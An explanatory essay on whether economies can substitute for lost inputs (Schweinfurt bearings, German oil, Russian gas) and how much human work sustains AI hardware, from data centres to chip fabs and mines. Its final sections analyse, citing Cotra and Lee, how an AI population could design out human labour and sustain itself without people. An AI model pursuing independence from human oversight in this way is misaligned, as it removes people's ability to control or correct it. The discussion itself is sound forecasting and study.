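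This made Olson critical of planning models with fixed proportions, such as Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, which record how much of each input an industry uses per unit of output. If every tank needs the same number of ball bearings, half the bearings means half the tanks. This weakest-link calculation predicts a crippling blow because it assumes that nothing can be substituted. The American committee, by contrast, had asked about stocks and substitutes, but its information about German bearings was wrong.

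Schweinfurt is weaker support for Olson than it may seem, because the attackers stopped. They had recognized in their plan that a successful first raid would need immediate attacks on the rest of the industry, but they did not yet have enough bombers. Germany therefore survived only a partial, temporary loss. Golson thinks either side could have overcome a shortage of Swedish bearings only through long-term changes to its industry. Losing the Swedish supply would have been a larger and more lasting loss than the one the bombers caused, so the two views are compatible. Olson himself said that substitution had limits and gave oil as his example.

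### Why substitution failed for oil

Germany had little crude oil of its own. Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, and it relied on synthetic plants for nearly all its aviation petrol. In May 1944 American bombers began a sustained campaign against these plants. The plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September.

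The government responded much as it had at Schweinfurt. It gave another official overriding priority and as many as 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly running again about 10 days after the first raid, and after a raid in July it restarted within two days. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times, and from the first raid to the end of the war its output averaged 9% of capacity.

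Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force cut pilot training, and in December 1944 the army began its Ardennes offensive with too little fuel, hoping to capture Allied supplies on the way. Early in 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet army at the Vistula, but they had no petrol to move and Soviet forces overran them. The synthetic oil plants had also made much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, so munitions factories had to stretch the explosive in their shells with rock salt.

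Oil was harder to replace than bearings for several reasons. Supplies had been tight throughout the war, which left fewer unimportant uses to cut. Germany was already substituting synthetic fuel for imported crude before the bombing began, so it had used up that option. A huge chemical plant could not easily be split into small workshops. Germany also lost Romania's oil in August 1944, when the Soviet army arrived. Finally, an engine burns its fuel within hours, while a bearing already fitted to a machine can last for years.

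The Allies also bombed oil far more heavily. They dropped 18,328 tons on Leuna alone, about 50% more than in the whole campaign against ball bearings. If they had returned to Schweinfurt as often, bearings might now be the standard example of an input that Germany could not replace. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the material and how much from the persistence of the attack.

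The planners had ranked oil only third on their list of priorities, partly because they thought spare refineries would make up for some of the lost output. They left electricity off the list because they expected the grid to move power from one area to another. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the grid had been precarious and that losing much of it would have seriously affected war production. Nobody tested this, but German officials had feared that the Allies would discover the weakness. Planners can evidently overestimate substitution as well as underestimate it.

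### The German gas debate

In 2021 natural gas provided 27% of Germany's primary energy, and 55% of the gas came from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether their economy could survive without Russian gas. In *The Power of Substitution*, a look back at the debate, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) quote Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, who asked that March whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. On 7 March, a team of economists that included Moll and Schularick had published a forecast that the costs would be "substantial but manageable".

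The German chancellor warned that entire branches of industry would have to shut down. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), he called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. In the economists' multi-sector model, even a large shock had relatively low costs, provided that prices could adjust. Higher prices would push users to save gas or find a substitute, starting with those who could do so most cheaply.

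A simplified calculation shows why the two sides could be so far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gas accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and that 30% of the gas disappears. Treating everything else as a single input whose supply stays the same, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

*output after ÷ output before = (0.02 × 0.7^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.98)^(σ/(σ−1))*

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
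|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1% |

Most of the difference in the forecasts arises between assuming no substitution and assuming very little. Even if a plant has no alternative because its furnace runs only on gas, the economy as a whole can still substitute, because households can turn down their heating and the plant's customers can buy from a producer abroad. Elasticities this small are hard to measure, particularly over a few months, when substitution is harder than in the long run. An error of a few hundredths can lead a forecaster to wrongly predict a recession or miss one.

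Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. *The Power of Substitution* reports that Germany replaced a substantial amount of it with imports from other countries, and that households and firms also adapted. According to ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023), GDP figures had confirmed by May 2023 that the economy withstood the loss.

Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann were judging a forecast that two of them had helped to make. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann*, agreed that they had been right and added that a major shock for BASF need not be a major shock for the whole economy. He gave much of the credit to good policy, since models like theirs assume that governments leave price signals and incentives in place, and governments often fail to do so.

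Other objections concern how severe the test was. The winter of 2022–23 was mild, so households needed less gas for heating than in a cold year. The government also subsidised energy bills, which moved part of the cost from households and firms to taxpayers. But subsidies do not create gas and can even weaken the incentive to save it, so they better explain how people could afford gas than how the country managed with less of it.

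Imports are a more serious objection. Buying gas from other suppliers shows that Germany could do without Russia as a supplier, but not that German industry could do without gas. When a firm closes a plant and imports the product instead, the gas is still used, but in another country. The cut-off also came months after the March forecast, which gave everyone time to prepare. ECONtribute reports that the economy would have withstood a stop in April 2022 too, but this is a counterfactual estimate.

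The prediction of collapse was still clearly wrong. How well the lesson applies elsewhere depends on how much of the adjustment came from using less gas rather than finding more of it. Moll and colleagues mention China and Taiwan as possible future cases. Many countries sell natural gas, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a buyer who lost that supply would have far fewer other suppliers.

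### Time, slack and people to improvise

The length of a shortage matters as much as its size, because stocks run out. German factories had months to rearrange bearing production, while the repair crews at Leuna sometimes had only days between raids. Slack in the economy also delays the damage, but it is finite. Harrison and Voth describe how Britain and Germany each passed the burden of economic warfare on to civilians. In Germany, civilians eventually would give up no more, and war production began to fall.

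Outside suppliers can end a shortage without any redesign, as other gas exporters did for much of Germany's demand. When the whole system loses an input, there are no outside suppliers, so only redesign can end the shortage.

People did the improvising in every case. Engineers worked out which machines could take a plain bearing, officials moved workers to where they were most needed, and importers found new sellers. They needed to know how their equipment worked, and they needed either authority or a price that made the effort worthwhile. Some of the labour was coerced, as German war industry relied partly on forced foreign workers. But even at Leuna, where substitution failed, thousands of people were available to rebuild the plant after each raid. If an economy lost human labour, it would also lose the people who repair its plants and redesign its equipment.

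## Human work in making and running AI hardware

A data centre's computers run untouched until something breaks, and then a technician has to find and replace the faulty part. Chip factories, power stations and mines also rely on people for repairs, and for much of the other work that Cotra wants mapped. Companies have tried to design difficult human tasks out of all these stages. The best evidence comes from data centres, because Microsoft once ran one that nobody could enter.

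### Servers on the seabed

Microsoft began Project Natick in 2013 to test whether it could run data centres underwater. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific, its engineers sealed several hundred servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen. In spring 2018 they lowered it 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where it stayed for just over 25 months. The plan for such a data centre was to take any failed server offline and leave it in place.

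DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of the 855 servers in the sealed underwater tube failed, or 0.7%. Microsoft gives the number of servers in the tube as 864, which hardly affects the result. Of the 135 servers that Microsoft ran in an ordinary data centre on land for comparison, eight failed, or 5.9%. Microsoft describes the underwater failure rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. That ratio is uncertain because so few servers failed, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate on land runs from 3 to 24 times the rate underwater.

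The engineers suspected that the servers lasted longer mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump the components. The steady temperature of the sea may also have helped. The trial changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. If the engineers were right about people bumping components, keeping technicians out prevents some of the failures that would otherwise need repair.

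An operator who never repairs servers has to install spares instead. If the underwater failure rate held for five years, fewer than 2% of the servers would have failed by the end, compared with about 14% at the rate on land. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in an underwater data centre about every five years, so it would need only a small surplus to cover failures before then.

This design avoids individual repairs, but people still have to replace everything at once. Raising the tube took a full day and required unusually calm seas, a barge, winches and robots. A marine crew washed off the algae and barnacles, a truck took the tube to a yard on the Scottish mainland, and workers there unbolted the end and slid out the racks. A sealed room on land would not need boats, but it would need the same replacement every five years.

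Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had stopped its undersea data centre project. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data centres, told DCD that the project had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* (2024) notes that the company gave few details about why. eeNews Europe's *Microsoft cans subsea datacentre project* says that Microsoft's research had shifted to generative AI. The decision is therefore weak evidence against sealing servers in. The Chinese company Highlander had put a commercial data centre in the sea off Hainan in 2023.

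When asked whether Microsoft might run data centres with robots and no people, Walsh said the company was interested in robots mainly because new servers would be very heavy. She added that "we need people" and that she didn't want them to worry about their jobs. Her answer describes the company's plans at the time and is partly reassurance for its staff, but it doesn't show that the work can't be eliminated.

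Natick also tested servers from 2018, and racks of modern AI chips use far more power and give off far more heat. Nobody has published a comparable trial of a large AI cluster left unrepaired for years.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, mainly for the sunlight, although repair would be even harder there than on the seabed. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Because the light is nearly continuous, the satellites would need no fuel and little battery storage. They would also need no grid connection, so nobody would have to maintain power lines.

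In 2025, Google published a proposal for AI infrastructure in space, called Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) points out that technicians on Earth replace failed AI chips by hand, cheaply and fairly easily, but could not do so in orbit. It describes launching spare chips along with the others as the simplest alternative.

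Their design also avoids the need for people or robots to do the difficult work of assembling a single huge data centre in space. Google would instead fly many small satellites close together and connect them with beams of light. One example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of the centre of the group, with neighbours as little as 100 metres apart. In a laboratory, the researchers sent 800 gigabits a second each way over a short light beam, but they have not yet flown such a group.

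Companies have tested only very small systems in orbit. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the startup Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a satellite with four of its own chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. The satellite later sent back a haiku written by an AI model on board, which showed that the chips had survived the launch. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must stop to cool down.

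Chips are hard to cool in space because there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. *Pings in space*, from the Australian Computer Society, says that Google's chips can produce more than 100,000 watts of heat per square metre, while radiators get rid of only about 300. At that output, each square metre of chip needs more than 330 square metres of radiator. Heat and available energy also limited how much computing a Chinese university's satellite could do, according to measurements in *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

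Forethought thinks cooling data centres in space is more manageable than most people assume. It estimates that radiators made of light carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators from the International Space Station's era. A one-gigawatt data centre would then need roughly 2,800 to 5,900 tonnes of radiators, which would take 19 to 39 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket at 150 tonnes each. The older radiators would take more than 500 launches. Nobody has used the lighter radiators at close to this scale.

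Failed chips could be a larger problem. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose about 9% of its computing power a year to chip failures, radiation and mechanical damage, about 27 times the failure rate of Natick's servers. Without replacements, only 62% of the computing power would be left after five years. Each failed chip would also waste its solar panel and radiator. Forethought therefore adds about 40% to the cost of launches and of hardware other than chips, though it warns that the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

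Its estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years include $25.6 billion for the computing hardware in every case.

| Design | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, off the grid, with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
| On Earth, with solar panels and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
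| In orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital designs also assume lighter servers. Forethought puts the launch price in early 2026 at about $1,500 per kilogram, which would have to fall by more than 90% before servers in orbit could compete. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that the price could drop below $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX launched Starship about 180 times a year.

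In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million "Starmind" data-centre satellites. Wall (2026), in *Green light for Starmind*, reports that the company hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, doubts that the project will get beyond a pilot fleet. SpaceX's goal would take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the commission in this case, but the gap between the launches needed and those approved or cleared does not depend on his opinion.

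The usual figure for the lifespan of Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, is five years. If Starmind satellites lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would require 200,000 new ones every year. According to Wall, humanity has launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. Each replacement would need new chips, solar panels and radiators, and people still do much of the work of making these parts, preparing the rockets and inspecting those that return.

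Orbital data centres would therefore avoid repairs in the data centre but add work in satellite factories and at launch sites. An operator who only wants to avoid repairs could install spare servers in a data centre on Earth and then seal it. The stronger argument for orbit is the sunlight, but that helps AI systems become self-sufficient only if machines can also build and launch the satellites.

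### Carrying wafers and repairing the machines

Spare chips come from factories, where the integrated circuit long ago eliminated most of the work of joining separate components. These factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. An advanced wafer can go through more than 1,000 steps over about three months and travel between machines hundreds of times. Workers used to carry wafers in open plastic cassettes, which they sometimes dropped. Even in cleanroom suits, workers shed tiny particles that could ruin a chip.

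In the early 1980s, engineers at Hewlett-Packard developed a sealed box for wafer cassettes, with a standard opening. They also gave each machine a small, very clean enclosure in which it opened the box, so the wafers no longer touched the air that people had walked through. Factories that make advanced chips now use a later design called a front-opening unified pod, which holds up to 25 wafers. A vehicle on a ceiling track lowers the pod onto a shelf at the front of a machine. The machine unlatches the pod's door, and a small robot arm takes out the wafers one at a time.

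Wafers still have to be moved, but factories made the carrying easier to automate by using a pod that, much like a shipping container, lets a simple machine grip every load in the same place. The pod also avoids part of the cleaning, because the air in the rest of the room no longer has to be as pure as the air around the wafers. Almost every factory that makes chips on 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, uses this design, so it is far better tested than orbital data centres.

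Sealed pods carry wafers between machines, but technicians still have to maintain the machines themselves. A plasma etcher, for example, carves patterns into a wafer with an electrically charged gas, which gradually coats the inside of the chamber and wears out some of its parts. A technician has to let air into the chamber, open it, wipe off the deposits, replace worn rings and seals, close it and pump the air out again. The technician then checks for leaks and runs test wafers to make sure the machine is not shedding particles. If a seal is badly seated, the technician may have to start again.

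Equipment makers have redesigned some of this work. Many machines run a cleaning gas through the chamber between wafers, so technicians have to open it less often. Some can replace a worn ring through the door that wafers pass through. In December 2024 the American equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that can tighten bolts and clean parts of an opened chamber. A technician still has to bring it to the machine and supervise it. Factories also send many dirty parts to outside workshops for cleaning, which moves the work to a supplier.

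In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of the remaining work needs people. Lee assumes that factories have already automated most routine tasks and employ people mainly to fix machines, including on night shifts. He says these workers can know details as specific as which settings stop one machine from causing a particular fault, but admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Cotra expects companies to automate this work because they cannot build new factories fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that attempts to expand production in America have faced a shortage of trained people.

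Repairing a machine takes both knowledge and manual work, and AI may replace human knowledge first. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. The factory would then need fewer experts but would still need somebody to open the machine's chamber.

Microsoft's approach of leaving broken equipment alone would not work well in a chip factory. A data centre with 100,000 servers loses 0.001% of its capacity when one fails. A chip factory may have only 20 of its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and can cost more than $200 million each. If one fails, the factory loses 5% of its capacity for the layers they print. The factory cannot afford to keep many spares or to leave a broken machine idle for five years.

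### Solar panels that machines can install

A 100-megawatt solar farm has close to 200,000 panels, each weighing around 30 kilograms. Workers usually lift them onto steel frames by hand, often in great heat. In July 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robotic vehicle that puts the panels in place, and claimed it could halve the time and cost of this step. The job suits a machine because the panels are identical and the rows are straight and evenly spaced.

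By then, Maximo had installed nearly 10 megawatts of solar panels, and AES was aiming for 100 by 2025. American companies installed about 50,000 megawatts in 2024, so the target was about 0.2% of a year's total. The robot has been tested, but AES's figures for time and cost are its own claims about its product. People still have to prepare the ground, drive in the posts, connect the cables and repair the electrical equipment.

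The Australian company 5B redesigned its product so that nobody has to lift single solar panels onto a frame outdoors. It joins and wires the panels in a factory, with hinges between them, and a small crew unfolds them at the site. People or machines still have to join the panels, but conditions in a factory are much easier to control, so a machine has a better chance of doing the work.

Solar power also eliminates the work of drilling gas wells, maintaining pipelines and overhauling turbines. However, a data centre that runs day and night needs batteries or another source of power after dark. Forethought estimates that a solar-powered data centre costs about 15% more over five years with full battery storage than with gas backup. That extra cost is modest, but panels and batteries eventually wear out, and making them requires mines and factories.

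Because each panel is a small part of a solar farm, the owner can leave a dead one in place, as Microsoft planned to do with dead servers. But a failed main transformer can cut the whole farm off from the grid. Replacing the transformer takes a crane and a specialist crew, and in recent years buyers have often waited more than two years for a new one.

### Leaving the ore in the ground

Mining copper from ore that contains 0.6% copper means digging up, carrying and crushing almost 170 tonnes of ore for every tonne of metal, not counting the waste rock on top. Companies have automated some of this work with driverless trucks and drilling rigs. In-situ leaching makes much more of it unnecessary. Workers drill wells into the deposit, pump in a liquid that dissolves the metal, pump the liquid back up and extract the metal at the surface. The rock stays in place, so nobody has to dig, carry or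 crush it.

Mining companies now produce more than half of the world's uranium by in-situ leaching, much of it in Kazakhstan. This is one of the largest examples of a hard physical task disappearing from the supply of energy. The method works only if liquid can flow through the ore and the surrounding rock keeps it from escaping. Uranium often occurs in porous sandstone that meets both conditions, but most copper ore is too solid.

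One exception is a deposit at Florence, Arizona, where the copper ore is naturally fractured. Taseko Mines, a Canadian company, tested leaching there with a small group of wells between 2018 and 2020 and then built a commercial plant. The plant is designed to produce about 39,000 tonnes of copper a year, less than 0.2% of what the world mines. Leaching cannot supply the high-purity quartz used to make silicon wafers either, because the quartz does not dissolve.

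Crews still have to drill many wells, replace pumps and blocked pipes, and monitor the groundwater, which companies may have to treat for years afterwards. Leaching eliminated the haul trucks but made the mines more dependent on sulphuric acid plants. In early 2024 Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, cut its production forecast for the year partly because it could not get enough acid.

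### The work that no tested redesign removes

The hardest tasks to design out are unexpected repairs to large, expensive equipment. Operators can leave a few failed servers or solar panels in place, but nobody has found a way to run lithography machines, large transformers or ore-processing plants for decades without fixing them. Better sensors can warn of a fault and better parts can delay it, but somebody still has to replace the failed part.

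Irregular places cause similar problems. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling through cramped spaces to connect them. Satellites could remove the need for some of these cables, as Google's design links its satellites with light beams, but data centres on Earth would still need theirs. Building a new factory or mine also means working on a site that nobody has yet simplified for machines, and an AI population that had to grow would need to do this repeatedly.

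Suppliers further back in the supply chain may be the hardest to deal with because there are so many. Collier asked Cotra about the thousands of parts and materials involved, many of which offer much less profit from automation than chips do. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work, and thinks they will learn many physical tasks at about the same time, as AI models did with writing, coding and answering questions. If she is right, nobody would have to design a separate bypass for every pump, valve and seal. Otherwise, a data centre without technicians could still depend on people in a workshop to make its replacement seals.

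## The argument that an AI could design out the human work it depends on

No tested redesign removes the repair of large machines or the work of the many small suppliers behind a chip factory. But people designed those processes for other people to run, and a capable AI system might design them differently. An argument that self-sufficient AI could arrive sooner than it seems would go like this:

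1. AI systems stop depending on people when the last indispensable human task disappears.
2. Task lists describe recipes that engineers built around human hands, because hands were available.
3. Other recipes could supply chips and power without the hardest of these tasks.
4. AI systems, or companies using them, could find, test and build those recipes.
5. The new recipes would not bring human tasks that are just as hard.

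If all of this is right, machines could do without people at a lower level of ability than a list of today's tasks suggests. Cotra and Lee each raise parts of the argument in their Asterisk conversation, but neither states it in full. Lee also makes two of the main objections.

### When dependence ends

The claim that AIs stop depending on people once no indispensable task is left for people to do follows almost directly from Cotra's definition. But an AI population that still needed people could run on its stockpiles for a while after people disappeared, as German factories did after the raids on Schweinfurt.

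If AI systems lost their human technicians, they would have until their spare parts ran out to find another way to do the technicians' work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra allows that AI systems may "find a creative solution" even if they lack the robots to maintain a power grid. They could therefore survive the loss of a task that today's production process requires.

AI systems might also be able to do every task and still depend on people. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI systems that have become better at AI research without people than with them. She expects that, to run their own production, they would then mainly need AI installed in enough places and enough "actuators", such as robots, for it to operate. That would still take a great deal of construction, and a production process that needs no people doesn't make AI systems any more self-sufficient until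 somebody has built it.

### Machines made for human hands

Laboratory work can be hard to automate because the equipment was designed for people. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI system taught a robot to load an instrument that analyses liquid samples and was designed for manual use. The robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer and lower a plate of samples into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare, without pushing too hard. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, practised in a simulation and then on the real drawer. Its final routine took 32 actions.

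Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, made such work much easier for robots in its automated laboratory in Boston. It puts each instrument on a cart with a robot arm, connects the carts with a track and moves all samples in plates of one standard format.

Lee suggests the same approach for the whole economy. If cheap, reliable robots with poor hands became common, he thinks they could do most tasks, although people might "have to redesign all the machines in the world to have bigger knobs". He offers this as one way his forecast could be wrong. Bigger knobs would simplify the robots' surroundings but wouldn't bypass any task. A robot would still have to turn the knob, though it would need less skill to do so.

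Designing equipment for human hands explains only part of the difficulty, however. A technician would still have to clean a plasma etcher's chamber if its bolts were larger. A task list includes both steps that are hard because the equipment is awkwardly designed and steps that are hard because of physics or chemistry, and a forecaster who assumes that redesign could make them all easy will be too optimistic.

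### Recipes without the hardest tasks

Lee compares robots with aircraft. Engineers have built planes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a bird that is as energy efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. He thinks the human hand could be similarly hard to copy, because it heals itself and is based on a different kind of technology from steel and plastic.

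The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Airlines have never needed aircraft that can do everything a bird can, because airports have runways. The history of flight therefore suggests that engineers can deliver a service for a century without matching a natural ability, provided somebody builds and maintains the infrastructure that the cruder machine needs.

Cotra thinks a more energy-efficient technology that borrows from biology might even overtake robots as the route to self-sufficiency. She suggests AI systems might develop it by directing people and robots in laboratories. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI could eventually run in microscopic machines that copy themselves from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. If this were possible, it would bypass most of the mining, manufacturing and repair work on a list of today's tasks.

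Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves without factories, but not that such things could run an AI model. Cotra argues that it is hard to justify giving such a technology a very low probability, though she doesn't claim to know how it would work. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably figure something out, but thinks this could require a new paradigm that takes decades to develop. They disagree about how fast systems far more intelligent than the best human experts could discover radically new technology, and there are no historical examples of such systems.

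With more ordinary technology, the main objection is that a production method that avoids one hard task can depend on other hard tasks. A sealed data centre, for example, needs spare servers from chip factories whose own repairs nobody has designed out. AI systems therefore need a set of methods that work together and include no task that machines can't do, not just a way to avoid each hard task separately. However, machines may already be able to do most of the tasks by then, and when only a few hard tasks remain, a few successful redesigns can greatly improve the odds of finding such a set.

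### What an AI population could leave out

An AI population would not have to reproduce the modern economy, because it would need no food, clothing or homes. As its own customer, it could also drop many requirements that human customers impose and accept ugly, slow or inconvenient products when these were easier for machines to make, much as sauce makers accepted tomatoes bred for machine harvesting.

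An AI could also reduce the amount of hardware it needed. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a method that compresses part of a language model's working memory by a factor of about four. Savings like this let the same hardware run more copies of a model. The copies could also run slowly if no users were waiting for answers.

However, an AI population could not give up computing, and advanced chips are among the hardest things people make. It might use older kinds of chip, which need less demanding lithography machines, but those chips use more power for each calculation, so it would need more of them and more power stations. Dropping consumer goods would remove many human tasks, but probably few of the hardest ones.

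Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, thinks the chips and energy that support AI are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A company that makes pumps for chip factories may also sell them to food and medicine makers, and those sales help pay for its foundry. If the other customers disappeared, the pump factory would be far too large for the remaining demand, and somebody would have to design a smaller one. The AI population could choose its production methods more freely, but it would also have to replace many industries that now exist mainly to serve people.

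### Proposing a new process

Finding, testing and building a new process are different kinds of work, and there is much better evidence that AI can find a new process than that it can build one.

In *Context is all you need*, Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026) connected two AI agents to the software the chemical company BASF uses to simulate its processes. One agent planned the steps for separating a mixture. The other turned the plan into code, ran the simulation and corrected its own errors.

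In one test, the agents had to separate water from dioxane, a solvent. Ordinary distillation can't fully separate them because, at a certain proportion, the two liquids boil off together. The agents first proposed adding a third liquid, benzene, to carry off the water. When the researchers asked for lower running costs, the agents added another column, which could cut the energy demand by more than 60%. The researchers then asked what the agents would do if the pressure could be changed. The agents strongly favoured a process that uses no third liquid, because changing the pressure shifts the proportion at which water and dioxane boil off together.

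With this last design, nobody would have to supply, recover or top up the benzene, so the agents had found a small bypass. But they found it only after people lifted a restriction, and chemical engineers had already published the idea. The agents knew the liquids only by letters, so they could not look up a known answer, but they also could not consider that benzene is toxic.

They produced workable designs in all three main case studies but failed in two harder ones, in one case even after a hint. Schäfer and colleagues leave equipment sizing and full optimisation to future work. All the tests were run in a simulator, so they did not cover physical problems such as leaking or corroding columns.

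Chip design has moved faster. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their company's AI agent turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the 1.6 target, and perform roughly like a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a second version of the agent, which used newer AI models and spent 80 hours designing a chip to run language models with TurboQuant. It started from the published method, an existing software version and about a page of instructions.

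These are a company's reports on its own product. Nobody manufactured either chip, and limited computing power meant the agent could test the second design only on very short texts. Krishna and colleagues wrote in March that experienced human architects would remain critical, and in May that human review was the main bottleneck. They expect teams with such an agent to need only three to six months to develop a leading-edge chip, which now takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million. *QiMeng* (2025), which describes a similar project, lists guaranteeing that a design is correct as one of the four main obstacles to full automation.

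This progress automates design work instead of bypassing it. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that an AI method generated in less than five hours from examples of inputs and outputs, compared with about 5,000 hours of work for a human design. It reports that the method completely eliminated the manual programming and checking of circuit logic, but an algorithm still had to produce that logic. Faster chip design also doesn't remove the need to clean etching chambers, unless somebody uses it to design chips that cruder factories can make.

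### Testing it in a laboratory

A new recipe also has to work with real materials. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced an experiment with Ginkgo that aimed to make a protein more cheaply using the extracted contents of cells instead of living cells. An AI model chose what to test, and robots ran the tests.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots combined them in tiny wells and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

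Smith and colleagues describe human work in the experiments as mostly preparing, loading and unloading supplies, but their account of the six rounds shows that staff did more. In the first round, GPT-5's notes recorded that identical mixtures gave very different results. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately, changed others that were coming out of solution, and checked the new stocks by hand. Later they introduced a different piece of DNA and a better cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that reported the previous record. Performance then jumped, so the improvement was only partly due to GPT-5. Staff also left out most of the enzymes GPT-5 proposed because no company sold them.

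*Self-Building Labs* comes closer to an AI system changing its own equipment. Its main experiment made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The system wrote the 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, then directed an arm through 19 stages of moving, sealing and loading a plate. People had mixed the chemicals, filled the plate that the robot drew from, described the laboratory and approved the plan.

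In another test, a stirring device lacked a holder for its glass vials. The system designed one, printed it on a 3D printer, lifted it off with a robot arm and pressed it into place. Bai and colleagues tested their more ambitious plans only in simulation, including a robot that carries samples between floors by lift.

People do similar chores in other laboratories. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and tested some of them with robots. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that people still handled some physical tasks and set the boundaries of the research. AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai, coordinates more than 20 types of instrument, but according to Playtech.ro's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China*, staff still supply the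 chemicals, maintain the equipment and supervise. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026), an agent chose measurements and identified failed experiments within limits that people set, and chemists confirmed its readings.

Some of the remaining human work requires judgement, and some requires physical handling. The title of a Scientific American article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that some repairs don't need anyone on site. Better AI could take over those repairs without better robots, but it would need better robots to refill a bottle or replace a worn pump. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) argues that automated laboratories have gained intelligence at the expense of their grounding in the physical world.

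### From a laboratory to a working plant

The experiments were also small enough to run in large numbers, an advantage that factory designers lack. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that AI has made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no time or money. Biology is harder because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Ginkgo reduced this problem by using about 20 millionths of a litre for each test, but factory designers cannot build 29,527 chip factories to see which works best.

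Mistakes can also do more harm in a factory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to physical equipment can damage it, waste scarce materials or endanger people. A set of the masks that carry the circuit patterns for the most advanced chips costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna and colleagues. Simulation can eliminate many bad designs first, but it detects only the kinds of problems that its programmers included. None of these systems built an industrial plant, started it up and found out why it did not work.

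People could build the first plant without necessarily undermining the argument, because they would be needed only once and the plant could then run without them. But Cotra's definition requires an AI population to keep growing indefinitely. Machines that could only run the first plant would last no longer than it did, so they would eventually have to build the next one themselves.

A redesign can remove the need for some of the tacit knowledge that Lee discusses, the know-how that exists only in people's heads. For example, a factory that stops using a machine no longer needs anyone who knows its quirks. But if the factory replaces it with a new machine, nobody yet knows that machine's quirks, and somebody has to discover them by running it.

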